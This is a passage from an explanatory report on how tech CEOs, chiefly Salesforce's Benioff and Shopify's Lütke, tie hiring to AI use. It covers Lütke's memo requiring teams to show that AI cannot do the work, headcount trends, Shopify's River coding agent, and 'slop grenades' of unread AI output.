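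Benioff's statements about the hiring freeze may be accurate even though they advertise Agentforce, but he is careless with numbers. In the TBPN interview he spoke of "10, 20, 30,000 companies" adopting Agentforce, but ITPro pointed out that Salesforce's official figure was just over 12,000. The freeze has also turned out to be an odd advertisement for the product. In 2024 Benioff named Agentforce first among the tools that had made his engineers more productive. By 2026 he was praising Anthropic's coding agents and expected to pay Anthropic an amount equal to more than a third of Agentforce's $800 million in annual recurring revenue.

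### Fewer support staff, more salespeople

The part of Benioff's 20VC answer about job losses got less attention. In August 2025 he said that Salesforce had cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to 5,000, a 44% reduction, according to Fortune (2026). Agentforce is meant to answer customers' questions, so it is linked much more directly to support jobs than to engineering jobs. By December 2025 the agent on Salesforce's help site had handled two million conversations.

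By contrast, Benioff said in January 2026 that Salesforce had hired 20% more account executives that year. The month before, he had guessed that there were about 15,000 of them, so the increase would be about 2,500, more than he had planned. He said agents can answer questions and pick out promising customers but are "not exactly" selling yet, so someone still has to visit customers and show them how the technology works.

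In July 2025, between the hiring freeze and the news about support, Benioff argued in the *Financial Times* against the idea that mass unemployment was coming. He wrote that people are not helpless and can choose to guide AI and work in partnership with it. Salesforce is a fair test of this claim, and the result is mixed. Its total headcount went up, but Benioff was the one who chose how the company would use AI, and a support worker whose job has gone can't necessarily become an account executive.

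In ITPro's *Marc Benioff thinks AI isn't quite ready to replace software engineers*, he also argues that AI models must not be good enough to replace engineers yet, because the leading AI companies have the best models and "they are still hiring a lot of engineers". That doesn't quite follow, because those companies, like Nvidia, are growing very fast. Salesforce, whose revenue grew by about a tenth in fiscal year 2026, is probably a better guide to what an established software company will do.

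## Lütke: show that AI cannot do the job

### The memo

Lütke sent his memo to all of Shopify's staff in late March 2025 and posted it on X on 7 April. Willison (2025) called it a "self-leaked memo", since Lütke published it himself while someone else was leaking it. In Shopify's *Reflexive AI usage* (2025), the copy on the company's careers page, he makes six points:

1. Everyone at Shopify has to use AI effectively. Lütke doubted that it was "feasible to opt out".
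2. Teams should rely mainly on AI when they explore ideas for a prototype.
3. Performance and peer reviews will include questions about AI use.
4. Employees teach themselves, but they share what they learn, including what went wrong.
5. Teams have to consider AI before they ask for more people or resources.
6. All of this applies to Lütke and the other executives too.

The version on X is longer than this copy, which Shopify describes as complete. In the X version, Lütke also wrote that he had seen colleagues use AI to get "100X the work done", and that in a company growing by 20–40% a year, everyone has to improve at least that fast to keep their place. This helps to explain the fifth point, because if each employee's output grows as fast as the company, the company can grow without adding anyone.

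"Before asking for more Headcount and resources," Lütke wrote, "teams must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI." He suggested that they imagine AI agents had already joined the team, which he said could lead to "really fun discussions and projects".

The press reported a stricter rule than the one Lütke wrote. Nolan (2025), in *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can't do jobs before asking*, reported that Shopify would hire only if employees could prove that AI couldn't do the work. Lütke wrote "demonstrate", which is weaker than "prove". He also wrote "more Headcount", so the rule may not cover replacing someone who has left.

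### Who has to show what

Normally, a manager who wants another engineer has to show that the work is worth doing and that the team has no time for it, and anyone who thinks AI could do the work has to show that it can. Under Lütke's rule, the team has to show that AI can't. This change matters most when the evidence is unclear, since the team then doesn't get its engineer. In spring 2025 the evidence was often unclear because coding agents were still new and improving quickly.

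There are good reasons to make the team show that AI cannot do the job. The team knows its own work best, and if it goes without an engineer it needs, it can ask again in three months, whereas a company that hires someone it doesn't need has to find that person other work or let them go. But the team wants the engineer, so it has little reason to try hard to make AI succeed. The memo doesn't specify who decides or how much evidence is enough, and a manager whose job is to control costs will be biased against hiring.

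Wrong refusals can also be expensive. The Swedish financial technology company Klarna used AI heavily and shrank its headcount by 38% between 2022 and 2024. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that it had cut costs too far, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job*.

Suppose a team of six engineers wants two more so it can connect Shopify's checkout to 18 more payment services within a year. Before asking for them, the team has a coding agent build three of the connections and records how long each kind of work takes.

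| Work on one connection | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 3 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
| Reviewing the code | 0.5 weeks | 1 week |
| Arrangements and tests with the payment service | 1.5 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| Total | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |

If an engineer works 45 weeks a year, the 18 connections take two engineers without the agent (90 weeks) and 1.2 with it (54 weeks). So AI can't do the job alone, but the team doesn't need two more people. It may not need any more people if agents also saved the six existing engineers a fifth of their time, since that would free the equivalent of the 1.2 engineers required.

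The memo is about whether a team can get its work done using AI, but the press reported the rule as being about whether AI can do a new employee's whole job. AI can make a hire unnecessary by saving everyone on the team a little time, even if it couldn't replace any one of them.

### What would count as enough

Taken literally, the rule is impossible to satisfy because, as Forrester objected, nobody can prove a negative. The team tried one agent on three connections, but a sceptical manager could always reply that a better prompt or next quarter's model would have done the rest.

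On a weaker reading, the team need only show that it made a serious attempt and explain what got in the way. The wording favours this reading, since Lütke asked teams to show "why" they couldn't manage, and his mention of "fun discussions" fits an explanation better than a proof. But a team could appear to comply without a serious attempt, by giving an agent a vague request and reporting that it failed.

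A manager could avoid both problems by asking for a narrower claim, such as "with the agents we have now, we will still need at least one more engineer this year". Three trial connections are decent evidence for that. The team would have to show its records, but it wouldn't have to rule out every possible use of AI. The claim would also apply only to this year, which makes sense when agents improve so much within months. But that rapid improvement is also an argument against hiring, because an engineer usually stays for years and the trial only shows what AI can't do today.

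### The critics, and Duolingo's memo

The published criticism came mostly from outside Shopify. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Kristine Schachinger, a digital marketing consultant, replied to Lütke on X that she couldn't recommend a company "so recklessly throwing their good humans to the wind" for code that often doesn't work. Her criticism is wrong in one respect, since the memo didn't dismiss anyone. Employees had good reason to keep quiet in public, so their silence doesn't show that they agreed. Lütke was only guessing when he said that whoever leaked the memo was acting in bad faith.

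Forrester had more practical complaints. It wanted employees to be "judicious, not reflexive" about AI, because many of them don't know when it is the wrong tool. It also said companies that leave people to teach themselves do worse than those that organise training. And it thought Lütke's question about autonomous agents set unrealistic expectations, because agents could not yet do most of what had been promised. That last criticism was reasonable in April 2025 but quickly went out of date.

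Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, got a much angrier reaction the same month. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told its 900 employees that the company would hire only for work it couldn't automate, and would consider AI use in performance reviews. Unlike Lütke, he also said Duolingo would stop using contractors for work AI could handle. Many users threatened to leave. Some objected that language teaching needs people who understand the context, and others accused the company of choosing AI over its workers.

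Three weeks later, von Ahn wrote that he did not see AI "as replacing what our employees do" and that Duolingo was still hiring as fast as before. If so, its hiring rule had not yet reduced hiring, though three weeks is too short to judge the rule's effect.

Von Ahn went further in May 2026, when he told *Fast Company* that AI's writing had impressed him in demonstrations but didn't match his staff's creativity when Duolingo used it on a large scale. *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes his example of a company that needs 1,000 stories for learners and finds that 20% are "pure slop". Someone has to read all 1,000 to find the 200 bad ones. A team that tests AI on five stories could easily miss this problem, so a trial before a hiring decision can make AI look too good as well as too bad.

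### Shopify's headcount

Shopify's headcount was falling long before the memo. Forrester puts it at 11,600 in 2022, 8,300 in 2023 and 8,100 at the end of 2024, while the company grew by at least 21% a year. Nearly all of the drop came before coding agents existed, so they can't explain it.

Shopify's headcount seems to have stayed level or fallen somewhat since the memo, though the figures are rough. 20VC's *Shopify's Tobi Lütke on How AI is a Scapegoat for Mass Layoffs* (2026), the notes to a podcast interview in May, gives "over 8,000 employees". That number may be old, because the notes also give annual revenue as over $7 billion, and The Stack's *Prescient or toxic* had already reported $8.8 billion for 2024. In Podcast Digest's *Shopify CEO on How AI is a Scapegoat for Mass Layoffs*, a machine-made summary of the same interview, Lütke puts the headcount at 7,500 to 8,000. In September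 he said that 7,000 people were in the company's chat system.

We would expect that if the rule worked, but also if Shopify had continued as before. At the 8% attrition assumed above for Salesforce, Shopify would still have to hire about 650 people a year to keep its headcount level.

According to Podcast Digest, Lütke hopes that Shopify will still have 7,500 to 8,000 people in five years, with each of them 100 times as productive. Output per person would have to multiply by two and a half every year. Shopify would then keep its present number of employees only if it found 100 times as much work worth doing.

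In the same interview, Lütke argued that companies announcing layoffs had hired too many people during the pandemic and were using AI as a scapegoat. Shopify's own numbers fit this explanation, since it made its big reduction before AI could have been the reason. His claim that AI isn't causing layoffs is consistent with asking his teams to try AI before they hire. But a company that grows without adding jobs is bad news for people looking for their first job. Lütke had expected young programmers to have an advantage with AI because they had no old habits, but he now thinks experienced engineers get more out of it because they are better at steering agents.

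### How much of the code comes from AI

Shopify has its own agent, River, which works in Slack, the company's chat system. Employees can ask it questions about the company or tell it to change software. It can read Shopify's code, run tests and submit pull requests. In Farnam Street's *Tobi Lütke*, a transcript of a September 2026 podcast, Lütke says River works only in open channels so that employees can learn by watching how their colleagues use it. He compares this to how junior engineers used to learn by sitting near senior ones.

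Three figures for AI's share of the programming have come out in 2026, and they measure different things.

| Date | What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May | Merged pull requests that River helped to complete in 30 days | 3,536, about an eighth of the total |
| May | Code generated by AI | Over 50% |
| September | Pull requests that start from conversations in the company chat | "Up to about 50%" |

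The River count comes from Shopify's engineering data, as reported by the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *Shopify執行長稱「程式設計師」時代已結束 AI讓多年開發工程縮短至一個週末* (2026). It is the most precise of the three, and it implies that Shopify merged about 28,000 pull requests in those 30 days. But a pull request can change one line or thousands, so an eighth of the pull requests could be almost any share of the code.

The 50% figure for May comes from 20VC, which doesn't define it. It is compatible with River's one-eighth share, because engineers also use Claude Code and other agents on their own computers. The September figure is Lütke's estimate of the share of pull requests that begin in chat. If River writes all of those, its share roughly quadrupled in about four months. Some of that increase may not be real, because River's May figure counts only changes that Shopify merged, while Lütke was talking about proposed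 changes.

In November 2026, Lütke gave a much larger number, telling the podcaster David Senra that Shopify was merging code changes 10 to 100 times as fast as before, according to 自由時報. Such a wide range can't be a careful measurement. He also said that groups of agents with different roles, which he calls "factories", could turn a decision made on Friday into working software by Monday, and that he had rewritten Shopify's code storage system over a weekend, which would once have taken years.

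In an account of rewriting its app, published the same month, Shopify said that every pull request needs human review. AI makes the first check, and then an engineer decides whether the change suits the product and the design of the system. This seems hard to sustain at the speeds Lütke describes. If engineers used to spend four hours a week on reviews, ten times as many pull requests would take them 40 hours, unless each review became much quicker.

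Lütke sees this problem too. He told Senra that human review would be less and less able to keep up, and that engineers should build automated tests and use formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. An online shop could use it to check that its checkout never charges a customer twice. But someone still has to decide what the specification should be, and formal verification doesn't show whether it is a good one.

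### "Slop grenades"

When the host of the September podcast asked whether AI had made anything worse at Shopify, Lütke said that lazy workers, who used to produce too little, now produce too much. Some tell an agent to make a change, approve the result without really reading it and leave colleagues to discover that it looks wrong. Others send long AI-written emails, which the recipients then ask an AI to shorten. People at Shopify call these "slop grenades".

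This is a problem for the headcount rule. A team that uses AI to avoid hiring may pass some of the work to whoever reviews its code or reads its emails. The team would record a saving even if the company as a whole saved nothing.

In a survey that Osmonbekov cites, BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab asked 962 American desk workers about "workslop", AI output that looks finished but needs fixing. Just over half admitted to sending some, and this was more common where employers encouraged AI use. The 38% who had received it estimated that fixing it took 3.4 hours a month. That is about 2% of a full-time job, too little to cancel out a productivity gain like the 30% that Benioff claims for Salesforce. But these are workers' own estimates, and they leave out any bad work that nobody noticed.

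Osmonbekov presents Lütke as one of several technology leaders who are "changing their tune". That is true of von Ahn, but much less true of Lütke. In the memo, Lütke asked for effective use of AI and called this a skill that takes practice, so he was never asking people to pass unread code to colleagues. In the September interview, he still called "reflexive reaching for AI" one of the most important skills to build, but added that "Machines can't take responsibility", so a person has to answer for the result. Forrester's warning about reflexive use nevertheless looks justified, because people who reach for AI by reflex are more likely to send on something they haven't read.

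### The review question that didn't count

The memo's third point, the question about colleagues' AI use, mattered less than it seemed. By late October 2026, Lütke was saying that the answers "didn't matter", according to *Shopify CEO* (Southern, 2026). *Tobi Lütke* (Dobler, 2026), a German article published a day later, likewise reports that the question never counted. Lütke's remark probably comes from an interview in the newsletter Sources, which *Tobi Lütke on the AI agent revolution and future of Shopify* (ClawBeat, 2026) dates to 28 October.

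Southern explains that asking the question can give a company "a reputation to live up to". Employees who have to rate each other's use of AI will conclude that the company expects them to use it, whatever happens to the ratings. The memo described feedback from colleagues only as "valuable" and did not say it would affect pay. Still, many employees must have assumed that an item on a performance review counted, and some may have used AI mainly to be seen using it.

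In May, however, Lütke had said that Shopify's reviews do record how much AI adds to an engineer's impact, according to Podcast Digest's *Tobi Lütke*, another machine-made summary. He thought it unkind to hide from an engineer that an equally good colleague was now far ahead because of AI. The two remarks are compatible if Shopify ignores colleagues' ratings of how much someone uses AI but has managers assess what that person achieves with it. Shopify had already tried ranking employees by how many tokens they used, but removed the ranking because it quickly had bad effects.

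Given this admission, the headcount rule may also have been meant mainly to change habits. Shopify has not published how many requests it refused, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule ever stopped a team from hiring.

### The end of typing code

In the Senra interview, released on 22 November 2026, Lütke said that the job of sitting at an editor and writing code line by line is over. 自由時報 reports that he expects people who describe what they need, design the system and verify the result to take over. This is close to Huang's view that coding is a task and not the job, although Lütke calls the typing itself a job. He advised engineers to become too good to ignore.

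He had been a little more cautious in September. He told Farnam Street that "very, very, very few people" at Shopify write code directly, but that some still do for the most complex problems and for the code that keeps track of a program's changing data, which he called the hardest part to get right.

None of this settles how many engineers Shopify needs. The memo made teams justify each additional person in any job, including engineers who design and verify software rather than type it. Lütke expects the growth in jobs to come from there being more companies. At Toronto Tech Week in 2026, he said companies would be smaller but there would be "vastly more of them", according to *Tobias Lütke on AI*. He argued that only a few companies had ever been able to afford excellent engineering, and that the world lacks many good products as a result. Shopify would profit if he is right, because it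 sells software to people who start businesses.
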